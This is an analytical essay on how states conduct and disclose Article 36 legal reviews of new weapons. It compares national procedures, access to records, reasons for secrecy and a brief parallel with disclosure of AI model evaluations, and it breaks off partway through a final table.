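# Why so few states publish how they review new weapons, and what this suggests for the disclosure of AI model evaluations

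## What a weapons review is and what can be disclosed about it

A weapons review is a state's check on whether it could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers also call it a legal review, or an Article 36 review after the article that requires it in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Governments conduct these reviews internally, usually in their defence ministries and often years before the weapon enters service.

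Treaties ban some weapons by name, including chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Most of what armies own is subject only to general rules. These rules are abstract, as Jevglevskaja points out in *International Law and Weapons Review*, so somebody has to apply them to each new design. The Protocol gives that task to the state that wants the weapon. McClelland (2003), a British Army lawyer who reviewed land equipment, writes in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36* that some delegates to the negotiations proposed an international committee to judge weapons instead. The treaty did not create one.

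Jevglevskaja counts 174 parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not among them, though both review their weapons. Sources disagree on whether the duty binds such states. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, the handbook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that it applies to every state, since no state may use illegal weapons and each must therefore find out which ones are illegal. The United States says that it reviews weapons as a matter of policy and does not regard Article 36 as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, argues that the general duty to ensure respect for the law of war requires some review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but a narrower one than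 Article 36 demands.

### What the words of Article 36 cover

A party to the Protocol that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would "in some or all circumstances" break the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The drafters defined none of the key terms, so reviewers have had to settle their meaning in practice.

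"New" means new to the state concerned, so a rifle that one army has used for twenty years is new to the next army that buys it. McClelland adds that weapons already in service when a state ratified the Protocol fall outside the duty. Upgrades are harder to classify. McClelland does not count a weapon as new if engineers only make it lighter to carry, but a change in what it can do calls for another review. Buchan takes much the same view, and gives the example of software that defends a state's own computer networks until programmers alter it to pursue attackers into theirs. Australia intends to go further and review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan thinks the article does not require.

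The phrase "weapon, means or method" covers some equipment, software and plans as well as weapons. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen 2017), a set of country descriptions from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives Germany's working definitions. A means of warfare is an object that directly influences offensive or defensive capabilities without being a weapon, and a method is a plan, concept or doctrine for a way of operating. McClelland gives a mine-clearing vehicle as an example of equipment that is not a weapon but needs a review. In McClelland's view, a communications system that works out a target solution also falls under Article 36, but one that only displays the positions of military units does not. Buchan similarly counts Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected militants in Gaza as potential targets,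 as a means of warfare, even though officers made the final decisions.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" matters most for what a review produces. Poison is unlawful in any use, but most weapons are lawful in some settings and unlawful in others, and the reviewer has to say which settings are which. A weapon with a very wide blast may be acceptable against a tank column in open country but very hard to use lawfully against a single target in a town. The reviewer can approve it and write that limit into the approval. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Lawand follows, limits the review to the weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon.

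### How a review proceeds

No treaty prescribes the steps, but the known national procedures have much in common. A review begins with a request. In Belgium, anyone running a programme to study, develop or buy a weapon must notify the defence ministry's legal department as soon as possible. Early notice saves money because a state may otherwise spend years on a weapon it cannot use. It also gives the lawyers some influence. McClelland warns that a purchasing team may not properly consider legal advice that is not timed to its main decisions.

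The requesting office then supplies a technical file. German reviewers normally receive a full technical description covering the weapon's intended use, actual effects, reliability and remaining risks, along with any medical opinions on its effects on the body and a description of its effects on the environment. Lawand's checklist is longer and includes failure rates, the area the weapon covers, the expected size of the wound and the likely death rate among those it hits. Some of this information comes from the manufacturer. McClelland notes that manufacturers emphasize a weapon's strengths in their papers and may even claim that it is legal. The state has to check such claims itself.

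Reviewers can ask for tests when the file is incomplete. Belgium's military academy fires non-lethal projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and models the impact numerically. The country's review commission has used the results to recommend guidelines on safe distances. Computer simulation can replace live trials that are too expensive. It also helps reviewers assess how much military advantage the weapon brings, which wound tests cannot measure.

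That question matters because of the law the reviewers apply. They first look for a specific ban or restriction in a treaty that binds the state or in customary law, such as the bans on expanding bullets and on weapons that injure mainly by fragments invisible to X-rays. If they find none, they turn to the general rules. One prohibits weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and most states read it as a balance between the harm to combatants and the military purpose. An ICRC project of the 1990s tried to replace the balance with medical thresholds, such as a death rate above 25% in the field. Government experts objected, and McClelland concluded that the project provided "only half the equation". Another general rule prohibits indiscriminate weapons, those that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the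 law requires. Reviewers also consider widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Lawand thinks they should finally ask whether a weapon that no rule covers offends "the principles of humanity" or the public conscience, terms taken from the Martens clause. Buchan regards the clause as an aid to interpretation, not a separate test.

The Dutch procedure allows three outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, and rejection. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that by 2017 Dutch reviewers had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. The reviewers also tell the requesting office early when a rejection looks likely, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else. A short list of formal rejections would therefore be poor evidence that reviewers seldom object.

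### A duty to decide, without a duty to publish

Article 36 requires states to determine whether a new weapon is lawful, but it sets no procedure, names no authority and does not mention publication. The British non-governmental organisation Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, adds that no international body oversees compliance and that states have agreed no common standards for reviews. According to the ICRC's commentary, which McClelland quotes, even a state that finds a new weapon unlawful is "not automatically obliged to make public its finding".

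Article 84 of the same Protocol requires the parties to send one another, through the treaty's depositary state, their official translations of the Protocol and "the laws and regulations which they may adopt to ensure its application". Lawand concludes that a state must share its review procedure with the other parties, but not its findings. The argument is sound for procedures set out in laws or regulations, but a reluctant government could maintain that an internal instruction is neither. Of the six states whose procedures were available to the ICRC in 2006, only Sweden had set out its procedure in a government ordinance. The other five relied on instructions, directives or orders of their defence ministries. Article 84 also does not require states to disclose anything to the public or to states outside the Protocol.

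### Levels of disclosure and kinds of recipient

A government can thus be open about one part of its reviews and silent about the rest. Six levels of disclosure cover the possibilities.

| Level | What the state reveals | Duty to share it under the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | That it carries out reviews, or has reviewed a given weapon | None in so many words |
| Procedure | Who reviews, at what stage, and with what authority | Yes, towards other parties, on Lawand's reading of Article 84 |
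| Criteria | Which rules the reviewers apply and how they interpret them | Only as far as the procedure contains them |
| Test methods | How the state measures a weapon's performance and effects | Only as far as the procedure contains them |
| Findings | The outcome for a given weapon, with any conditions | None |
| Evidence | The data and reasoning behind the outcome | None |

A state can disclose at a higher level without disclosing at the lower ones. For example, a ministry can announce that a missile has passed its review without ever explaining what passing involved.

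A state must also choose who receives the information. The widest audience is the public, which includes journalists, researchers and adversaries. A state can instead inform all other states, or only its allies. It can also inform a state that is buying the weapon, which needs the seller's data because it must carry out its own review rather than rely on the seller's. Finally, it can inform an independent body, such as a court, an auditor or an international inspectorate, that could check the review without publishing it. Disclosure is confidential when a state gives information to a named recipient but not to the public.

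To see how the levels differ, suppose an army wants a new rifle bullet that pierces body armour. The obvious legal worry is the ban on bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body.

If the defence ministry says only that it has reviewed the bullet, readers learn that somebody considered the law, but not whether a committee spent six months on it or one official spent an afternoon. They could tell if the ministry also published its procedure, which might show that three lawyers, an engineer and a military doctor sit on the committee, and that the army may not sign a production contract before they report. Readers would then know who could object to the bullet, but they still wouldn't know what counts as grounds for an objection.

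That would require the ministry to release its criteria. Perhaps it treats a bullet as expanding only if the metal jacket opens in soft tissue at the ranges where soldiers normally shoot. An outside lawyer who knew nothing about this particular bullet could still dispute that interpretation, for example because it ignores very short ranges. Releasing the test methods would let a ballistics expert assess the testing. If the laboratory had fired 200 rounds, half of them through armour plate, into blocks of gelatine at distances of 50 to 400 metres, the expert would notice at once that nobody had tested the bullet at ten metres, as in fighting inside a building.

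The next thing a state could disclose is the findings, in this case that the committee approved the bullet on condition that soldiers do not use it at under 50 metres. Other governments and aid organisations would learn what the army may do with the bullet, and could later compare that with what its soldiers did. But they would have to trust that the tests supported the decision unless the state also disclosed the evidence. The laboratory's records might show that 9 of the 200 bullets broke apart, all at the shortest distance, and a reader could then judge whether the condition went far enough. An enemy could also learn from those records how much armour the bullet defeats at each range.

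How useful each release is depends on who receives it. An ally that plans to issue the bullet to its own troops would want the laboratory records and could keep them secret. The public may gain more from the criteria, because they can inform debate about every bullet the army buys.

### The parallel with tests of AI models

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Companies run these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and report on the tests in a system card, a document published with the model. An evaluation produces measurements and seldom a legal ruling, so it is closer to the testing stage of a weapons review than to the whole review. The two are comparable because the ministry that wants a weapon, like the company that wants to release a model, usually does the assessment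 itself and keeps the results. Outsiders depend on what the ministry or company decides to show them, and the six levels of disclosure apply in both cases. For example, a developer can announce that it tested whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but publish neither the questions nor the answers.

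## What is publicly known about each state's reviews

The fullest comparison of national weapons reviews is still the 2017 SIPRI compendium. Boulanin and Verbruggen sent a questionnaire to the responsible authorities and used the answers to describe how nine states review weapons. Seven are European (Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK), and the others are New Zealand and the United States. All except the United States are parties to Additional Protocol I. The ICRC counted 174 parties in June 2024, and the Protocol entered into force for Andorra in December 2025, according to the entry *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The compendium therefore covers eight of 175 parties, fewer than one in twenty.

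The accounts come from the governments themselves. Boulanin and Verbruggen do not compare them with actual reviews, and they do not report how many governments they approached, so nobody can calculate a response rate. The answers also differ in depth, with Switzerland's entry filling about a page and the American one more than seven.

### What the nine governments described

All nine governments have disclosed their review procedures and criteria, at least in outline, by explaining who conducts the reviews and which law the reviewers apply. These outlines show that "reviewed" means different things in different countries.

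States differ in how much the reviewers' opinion counts. In New Zealand, no weapon may enter service unless the Director of Defence Legal Services has approved it. The Dutch defence minister makes the final decision, which binds all the armed forces. A German assessment is binding unless someone overrules it. Belgian, Norwegian and Swedish reviewers only give advice. Belgium reports that its forces usually follow the advice, and Norway reports that it carries significant weight. A Swedish authority that disagrees with the reviewers can appeal to the government. American forces may not buy a weapon until it meets the legal requirements, but the lawyer who reviews it generally has no power to impose conditions on its use.

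The reviewers' independence varies too. Sweden's delegation is a separate public body whose members the government selects. The other reviewers work within the defence ministry or the armed forces. In the Netherlands, the Chief of Defence chairs the commission that advises the minister. In Britain, a team of army, navy and air force lawyers at a military doctrine centre conducts the reviews, and a second lawyer checks each opinion.

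States also apply different criteria. Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK take human rights law into account, while American reviewers usually do not. Norway considers rules it expects to be bound by soon, but Belgium considers only current law. Germany and the UK exclude nuclear weapons. German reviewers expect data on a weapon's reliability, which Dutch reviewers normally leave to procurement staff. The Dutch review and final decision also cover wider policy questions, including possible bad publicity. Two careful governments could therefore examine the same weapon and reach different conclusions, and outsiders would not understand why if neither had published its criteria.

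The entries contain very little about results, and none gives the finding for a named weapon. Sweden reports two or three reviews a year. The Netherlands discloses a rough pattern of outcomes and adds that its commission has reviewed only one method of warfare. It also says the commission extensively rewrote one earlier opinion in 2015, but does not identify the weapon concerned.

### States outside the compendium

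Australia is the most obvious omission. In 2018 it submitted a paper called *The Australian Article 36 Review Process* to the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, includes the paper in its document list.

Parts of the Australian procedure were public long before that. Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey (2002), in *New wars, new weapons?*, described four national systems with help from officials and, for Australia, an academic adviser. They reported that Australia's Defence Legal Office used a standard list of questions. Reviewers had to establish how the weapon causes damage, what injuries it can inflict, whether its designers meant it to injure people and whether another weapon could serve the same purpose. Reviewers also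 received examples of past assessments, because the office kept a full record of its reviews and considered the old ones useful precedents.

Two other governments have since become more open. Jevglevskaja notes that Israel first presented its approach publicly in 2016, in a statement to the CCW talks, and that Denmark released its national regulation on reviews in 2018. Denmark's release is more useful to outsiders because they can hold a ministry to the text of a regulation, whereas a diplomatic statement can omit whatever its drafters prefer not to discuss.

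Some of the best descriptions come from individuals rather than governments. Jevglevskaja considers W. Hays Parks's account of the American system and William Boothby's account of the British one the most comprehensive of any national process. Both are by lawyers with long experience in government service. McClelland wrote while serving as a reviewer, but in a personal capacity. Such articles explain a great deal, but they do not commit the governments they describe to anything.

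### Who can see the records

The table shows what happens to the paperwork after a review. The entries come from the compendium, except Australia's, which comes from Daoust and colleagues.

| State | Detail beyond procedure and criteria | Who can see the records of a review |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Kinds of test for non-lethal projectiles | Unclassified, but only people who need to know |
| Germany | List of documents the reviewers normally receive | Decided case by case under domestic law |
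| Netherlands | Rough pattern of outcomes | Government employees who need to know |
| New Zealand | None of substance | Officials; the public may gain access under the Official Information Act |
| Norway | None of substance | Compendium silent; in 2002 the reports themselves were not usually public |
| Sweden | Number of reviews a year | Anyone may request decisions and documents that are not classified |
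| Switzerland | None of substance | Compendium silent |
| United Kingdom | None of substance | Compendium silent |
| United States | Published policies on testing and on some types of weapon | Classified; generally the office that produced them, though its lawyers often share them with other military lawyers |
| Australia | Standard questions for reviewers | Legal office keeps all reviews; Daoust and colleagues silent on public access |

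Norway, Switzerland and the UK all have general freedom-of-information laws, but the compendium does not discuss how they apply to weapons reviews. Missing information in the table therefore does not mean that the records are closed.

Belgian reviews contain no classified information, but they are still not open to journalists. A state that classifies many of its files can also release some of the others. Swedish law presumes that official documents are public, and in 2002 anyone could consult the delegation's register of documents. A requester could therefore learn that a file existed even if the authorities then used the Secrecy Act to withhold it. In most other countries, an outsider would not know which files to ask for.

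According to the compendium, New Zealand's defence force had kept a record of its reviews only within the previous decade, so a request under the country's access law about a weapon it bought in the 1990s might turn up nothing.

In 2002, Norway's access law covered the Chief of Defence's report to the ministry, except for any sensitive passages, but not the review committee's reports to the Chief of Defence. The public could therefore hope to read a summary, but not the reviews behind it. Norway replaced this system in 2003, and the compendium does not say whether the new one kept the distinction.

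Accounts of public access to American review records are hard to reconcile. Daoust and colleagues, who had consulted the Army's legal office, wrote in 2002 that most review reports were unclassified and that the public could obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act. Fifteen years later, the compendium described the records as classified because they contain proprietary data and classified information. The rules may have become stricter, or the earlier account may have covered only the Army's files and the later one the whole Department of Defense. In either case, the United States gives the most detailed public account of procedure in the compendium but has one of the most restrictive rules on records, which suggests that a state's openness about its review process is a poor guide to whether it discloses the results.

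### Individual reviews that became public

At least two American reviews are nonetheless public. Parks wrote both in the office of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's chief lawyer.

The first, from 1990, was about whether Army snipers could use a target-shooting bullet with a small opening at its tip. The legal difficulty was that the 1899 Hague Declaration bans bullets that expand in the body, and gives as an example those whose hard jacket does not entirely cover the core. Parks concluded that the bullet was lawful. The opening was a by-product of a manufacturing method that made the bullet more accurate at long range. He conceded that the bullet might break apart in the body, but argued that it was not designed to do so and that some ordinary military bullets were more likely to.

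The second memorandum, on the combat shotgun, appeared in *The Army Lawyer*, the Army's legal journal, in 1997. Germany had protested in 1918 that American shotguns caused unnecessary suffering. Parks reviewed that dispute and the weapon's later military use, and found the shotgun lawful too.

Both memoranda disclose the finding, the criteria and much of the legal reasoning. They summarise the technical evidence but do not reproduce the test records. A reader can still dispute the reasoning, for instance by objecting that the 1899 text concerns what a bullet does in the body, not what its designer intended. A reader told only that the bullet had passed could not raise that objection.

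Two approvals by one lawyer are weak evidence of how the United States reviews weapons, and even weaker evidence of how other states do. Governments also have the least reason to hide reviews like these, since each rebuts a foreseeable complaint about a weapon that the Army wanted to use. In 2016 the organisation Article 36 found no evidence that states share reviews in which a weapon failed. If governments release mainly approvals, the published reviews will make the process look more permissive than it is, and will not show what leads reviewers to reject a weapon.

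### How many states review their weapons

According to the best available count, in Jevglevskaja's 2022 book, at least twenty states have a review process or have officially confirmed that they do. The evidence is stronger for some states than for others.

By 2006, nine states had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a national mechanism for reviewing weapons: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the UK and the United States. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities of Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. When CCW states discussed unexploded munitions, Argentina, Denmark and Mexico indicated that they respect Article 36. In the talks on autonomous weapons, Russia, Italy and Finland asserted that they comply, and Israel described its approach.

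Thirteen of the twenty states are therefore counted because they confirmed their reviews to someone who asked specifically about them. The other seven were counted because of statements they made at diplomatic meetings, though Denmark has since published its rules. A government that says it complies with Article 36 may have a standing committee of lawyers, doctors and engineers, or it may have a legal adviser look over large contracts. Outsiders cannot tell which unless the government publishes its procedure.

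Eighteen of the twenty are parties to the Protocol, or about one party in ten.

Other figures are older or less precise. The ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons* (2016) put the number of states that conduct their own reviews at 15 to 20. Griffiths's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), an article for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, put it at fewer than 20. Buchan quoted Griffiths's figure in 2026, which adds no new evidence and does not contradict Jevglevskaja's higher count.

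Governments have talked more about their reviews since 2022, but this has not clearly added any states to the list. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, summarised a meeting in Sydney attended by experts from eight states. Seven of those states were already on Jevglevskaja's list. The eighth, Singapore, is not a party to the Protocol. Its presence suggests an interest in reviews, but attendance does not prove that a state has a review procedure, and some participants came from outside government. Wolf and colleagues still described the practice as "far from universal". Officials presented their national practices again in Geneva in March 2025, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). "At least twenty" therefore remains the most defensible figure.

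### What silence can mean

The remaining 157 parties may have no reviews, or may have reviews that they do not talk about. The evidence therefore supports the careful claim in Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 compendium, which was that researchers knew of few states with a formal mechanism, not that few states had one. Some writers have too quickly inferred that states without known reviews have none. Boulanin's *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015), for example, stated that the vast majority of states do not have a procedure.

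Daoust and colleagues identified two ways a state that publishes nothing about its weapons reviews might still have weapons reviewed. Its officials may carry out reviews without a formal procedure, so there is no document to publish, or it may rely on checks by the country that sells it the weapon. A third possibility is that the state deliberately keeps its reviews secret.

Later disclosures by a few states suggest that a state's silence is not reliable evidence that it conducts no reviews. Daoust and colleagues named nine countries with review mechanisms in 2002 and did not include the UK, although the compendium dates Britain's formal system to 1998. Switzerland was missing from the same list and from the ICRC's 2006 list, but those omissions were close to accurate because the Swiss did not review weapons systematically until 2007. Israel said nothing in public about its reviews before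 2016, and the date of its first statement does not show when they began.

These cases also suggest that the counts partly measure how hard researchers looked. The known total rose from nine in 2006 to at least twenty in 2022, partly because states such as Switzerland adopted new procedures and partly because researchers conducted interviews and read old conference papers more closely. The ICRC writes in its commentary on the Protocol that parties "can ask to be informed" about one another's procedures, and asking sometimes works. At a CCW meeting in 2007, according to a United Nations record, the ICRC asked about national mechanisms one day and a Swedish delegate explained Sweden's the next.

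There are still reasons to believe that most silent states have little to report. Disclosing that a legal committee exists reveals nothing about a weapon and earns some credit with other governments, so secrecy is a weak explanation for withholding even that. Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for small states that import a modest range of well-known equipment. Jevglevskaja thinks it reasonable to assume that most states have no review mechanism, and adds that some governments are openly sceptical of reviews. India has questioned Article 36 reviews in general, and China and Brazil have doubted their value for autonomous weapons.

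Jevglevskaja attended the CCW talks in March 2019 and observed that delegates invoked Article 36 so often that a newcomer might think most of their governments conscientiously reviewed their weapons. For *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*, Sanders and Cavdarski (2024) read all the written submissions that states made to these talks from 2013 to 2023 and found little development in the positions on legal reviews. A government's frequent praise for reviews is thus weak evidence that it conducts them.

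A state that has never mentioned a review procedure probably lacks a formal one, though Britain shows that this inference can be wrong. If a state is known to have a procedure but publishes no findings, one can infer almost nothing about how many reviews it has done or how many weapons it has rejected. If Sweden had not volunteered its annual figure, the Swedish and Belgian systems might look equally active from outside.

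### Too little practice for a customary duty

The shortage of information makes it harder to establish whether customary law requires states to review weapons. A customary rule requires a general practice among states and a belief, called *opinio juris*, that the law demands it. A customary duty would bind states that have not joined the Protocol, including India, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States.

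Jevglevskaja argues that neither the state practice nor the sense of legal obligation needed for a customary equivalent of Article 36 exists. The practice would have to be "extensive and virtually uniform", with states reviewing weapons from the earliest stage of acquisition because they consider themselves legally obliged to. Only about twenty states are known to review weapons, several of them only from a sentence in a diplomatic statement, which falls far short of that standard. Jevglevskaja also finds too little support for a more modest rule that would only require states to review a weapon before fielding it.

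Although 175 states have accepted the duty by treaty, Buchan explains why this is weaker evidence of a customary duty than one might expect. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain outside it whose behaviour could show that states would follow the rule without the treaty. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox. International courts have sometimes got around it by treating very wide and representative membership as evidence of custom, and the argument is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule. Supporters of a customary duty can therefore cite the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles and also addressed future weapons.

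Buchan accepts the Declaration as a precedent, but the passage that Daoust and colleagues quote from it does not fit well, because the parties were promising to negotiate together, not that each state would check its own weapons. They reserved the right "to come hereafter to an understanding" whenever somebody drew up a precise proposal about new inventions.

Buchan sees two more problems with treating the treaty's membership as evidence of a customary obligation. Most parties do not appear to do what Article 36 requires, so their membership is doubtful evidence of practice. The conduct of non-parties carries special weight in this method, but it is sparse and does little to support a custom. Israel and the United States are the only non-parties known to review weapons. The United States attributes its reviews to policy. Israel told the CCW in 2016 that reviews are "the best instrument" for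 ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them a customary obligation.

Buchan and Jevglevskaja disagree less than they first appear to. Jevglevskaja looks for a separate customary rule requiring reviews and finds too little state practice to support one. Buchan argues for a narrower review, derived from the broader duty to ensure respect for the law of war. Because that duty is already customary, Buchan's argument doesn't depend on finding many examples of states reviewing weapons. It remains unclear whether the duty requires a review or leaves states free to prevent unlawful weapons in some other way.

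Secret reviews might add to the state practice behind the argument that customary law requires weapons reviews. But they could hardly prove *opinio juris*, the belief that the practice is legally required, because a state that keeps its reviews secret also hides its reasons for conducting them. Other governments also cannot endorse or contest a practice they don't know about.

Fairly modest evidence would answer Jevglevskaja. Many more states would need to publish dated procedures that require an early review and cite a legal duty as the reason, but they would not have to release any findings. Procedures from states outside the Protocol would matter most. If India or Turkey issued a short directive accepting that international law obliges it to review new weapons, that would be better evidence of custom than many American reviews, because the United States would continue to describe its reviews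 as a matter of policy.

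## The case for keeping weapons reviews closed

Governments have seldom argued at length for keeping weapons reviews secret. They usually give their reasons in a sentence or two, in questionnaire answers, ministerial statements, refusals of freedom of information requests and UN meetings. Together, these reasons make a stronger case than any single government has put forward.

### Performance data and limits on use

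The British Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), a short public paper on how the ministry's lawyers work, contains the plainest official statement of the security argument. The ministry wrote that reviews "inherently deal with classified material" about how weapons perform and how forces use them, so national security will always limit any trend towards openness.

The ministry did not explain what an enemy would gain, but a review could reveal weaknesses for an enemy to exploit. To judge whether soldiers can direct a missile at a specific target, for example, reviewers need to know how often it misses and what confuses its guidance. A leaked review could do more damage than a leaked technical file, because reviewers look for a weapon's faults and write them down in one place. British reviewers receive the results of trials, live firing and computer modelling, and list this material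 in the footnotes to their advice.

Publishing the conditions on a weapon's use could also help an enemy. Dutch reviewers attach conditions to nearly every approval, and the armed forces then put them into operating instructions or binding directives. An enemy who learned that soldiers may not fire a certain bullet from less than 50 metres away would have good reason to fight indoors. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Dutch government restricts access to the reviewers' opinions partly because they contain operational information. It is reasonable to infer that an enemy could exploit a legal condition, though this claim appears in neither the Dutch nor the British statement.

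Governments do sometimes publish limits on their own weapons. In 2017, American policy was that after 2018 its forces would use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. A 2014 policy ruled out anti-personnel landmines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula, so adversaries could know where they would not face them. These were policy decisions about whole classes of weapon, not findings from reviews, and Washington chose which ones to announce. They show that a government can consider a published limit worth the military disadvantage, but not that every published limit is harmless.

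Outsiders can rarely check a claim that disclosure would endanger security. Drone Wars, a British group that monitors military drones, had been obtaining statistics from the Ministry of Defence under the access law since 2010. In January 2023 the ministry stopped answering and cited exemptions for security bodies, national security and defence. It cites the first two as alternatives, so that a requester cannot tell which one applies. When the group challenged the refusal, the tribunal heard some of the evidence in a closed session. Because the group was excluded from that session, it could not find out whether the figures had become more dangerous by 2023 or the ministry had only become more cautious.

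### Manufacturers' data

The United States and the Netherlands both cite manufacturers' proprietary data as a reason for restricting review records. Neither government explains what harm disclosure would cause, but reviewers depend heavily on information from manufacturers. Belgium's commission always asks for the manufacturer's technical description, and Swiss reviewers require documentation from the manufacturer. A company that expected its failure rates to reach competitors might share less information, which would make the review less thorough.

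How serious this is depends on the buyer's bargaining power. The Dutch commission can ask a producer to run tests that meet the commission's requirements, and a producer that wants the contract has good reason to agree. A small state buying a few hundred missiles off the shelf is in a weaker position. In either case, this is a reason to keep the company's data confidential, but not obviously a reason to withhold the state's own conclusion about whether it may use the weapon.

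### Legal advice given in confidence

The remaining official reason for keeping reviews closed is that they contain confidential legal advice. In July 2012 the British armed forces minister told Parliament that a review of Charm-3, a depleted uranium tank round, "comprises legal advice provided in confidence" (Harvey, 2012). The usual justification for this confidentiality is that lawyers who expect their advice to be published may leave out their doubts, and officials may stop asking awkward questions.

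The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees Britain's access law, has made that argument in general terms, though Harvey did not. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO backs reliance on professional privilege exemption for legal advice* reports the ICO's reasoning in a case about a local council: people find it harder to seek advice and conduct litigation if they cannot trust that the advice will stay confidential, so only "very strong countervailing factors" would justify disclosure.

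British ministries have used this reason successfully. In *Ministry of Defence* (2022), the Information Commissioner's Office considered a request for the legal advice behind the government's statement that its nuclear deterrent and a higher ceiling on its stockpile complied with international law. The ministry cited national security, defence, the confidentiality of advice from the Law Officers (the government's most senior lawyers) and legal professional privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. The Commissioner decided that privilege covered everything the ministry had withheld, and that the Law Officers' exemption covered some of it. The published summary includes no ruling on whether disclosure would have harmed security or defence.

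A British tribunal reached a similar result over a drone strike in Syria that killed two Britons. *Security bodies and legal advice* (2018), a post on the information-law blog Panopticon, reports that a journalist and Rights Watch (UK) asked for the legal advice and related correspondence. The Upper Tribunal held that privilege and the Law Officers' exemption protected the material. Neither case involved a weapons review, but they suggest that the ministry could withhold one without proving that its release would help an enemy.

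A state can keep its legal advice confidential and still publish the conclusion. Harvey announced that British forces could lawfully use Charm-3 in an international armed conflict, named the legal tests the reviewers had applied and gave a reason under each. For example, no treaty banned depleted uranium in weapons, and crew training, the round's design and automated targeting made it possible to use the round discriminately. The UK government's policy paper *Depleted Uranium* repeats the finding. The ministry disclosed the finding, the criteria and an outline of the reasoning, but not the advice or any test results from the round.

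Ministers have taken a similar approach to arms exports, publishing a summary of their assessment process but not the detailed analysis. Falconer was asked in March 2025 to publish legal advice on sales to Israel. *Israel* (Falconer, 2025), the reply given in April, referred to the summary, which the government had already published. In September, Falconer declined to release a research report used as evidence in a court case, because governments "do not routinely publish the detailed analysis" behind such assessments.

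The claim that lawyers are more candid in confidential reviews is hard to test, because nobody outside can compare a confidential review with the one the same lawyer would have written for publication. The two American memoranda by Parks, on a sniper's bullet and the combat shotgun, are consistent with the claim in that both read as defences of the weapon, but the Army may have released only the reviews that suited it. Swedish reviewers offer a better test, since they have long written their decisions knowing that anyone may request the unclassified ones. If publicity makes lawyers timid, Swedish decisions should contain fewer objections than confidential Dutch opinions.

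Legal privilege also suits some national review systems better than others. British reviewers give advice, but reviewers in New Zealand can keep a weapon out of service, which is more like a licensing decision than a lawyer's advice to a client.

### The reservation that states agreed on

In an early debate on transparency at the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, in April 2015, the most common objection was that the subject was premature. China, India, Belarus and Russia all said so, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2015), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on such weapons. Russia said that nobody had fully defined transparency, and doubted that states developing the technology would be open about it, given their commercial interests and the competitive advantage at stake. India warned that talking only about transparency would legitimise the weapons.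 Pakistan, which supported a ban, called Article 36 reviews a "purely national exercise". Germany and Sweden favoured sharing more, and Germany suggested using the CCW to make national review procedures public.

Most of these objections apply only to autonomous weapons, so they don't justify withholding a review of a rifle or a mortar bomb. Russia's point about commercial interests is more general, and a similar point soon entered the agreed texts.

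The wording goes back at least to October 2018, when it appeared in the *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The Group agreed that states should share their experience of certifying that weapons work as intended, while "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". A similar phrase qualified a call for independent ethics reviews during research and development. The Group also agreed that states must review new and modified weapons, but added no reservation there, presumably because it was not asking states to share anything.

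A year later, some delegations called for greater transparency in how states conduct reviews, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). The chair put this among the points not yet ready for consensus.

By December 2025 the Group had attached the reservation to legal reviews. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), its working draft of a possible agreement, it encouraged "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States" and added the same twelve words as in the 2018 passage on certification. This was a weaker request than in 2018, when the Group said that experience "should be shared". The 2025 wording was also provisional, because the Group treats nothing as agreed until everything is. UNODA lists a newer version of the text, dated 5 June 2026, and a final report on the year's work.

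The reservation made more sense in its original place, because experience of certifying a weapon includes test results, which can reveal military and commercial secrets. "Relevant practices" most naturally means procedures, criteria and perhaps test methods, most of which contain no such secrets. A state could still cite the reservation to avoid describing its review committee, and no other state could accuse it of breaking a commitment. Because the Group decides by consensus, Russia, India and Germany all had to accept the wording, and a qualification this loose may have been necessary to get their agreement. States did not include the confidentiality of legal advice, the reason for secrecy that has worked best for British ministries at home.

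### How far each reason reaches

The table sets the three official reasons against the six levels of disclosure. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above.

| Level | Security | Manufacturers' data | Confidential legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Weak, unless the weapon itself is secret | None | None |
| Procedure | Weak | None | None |
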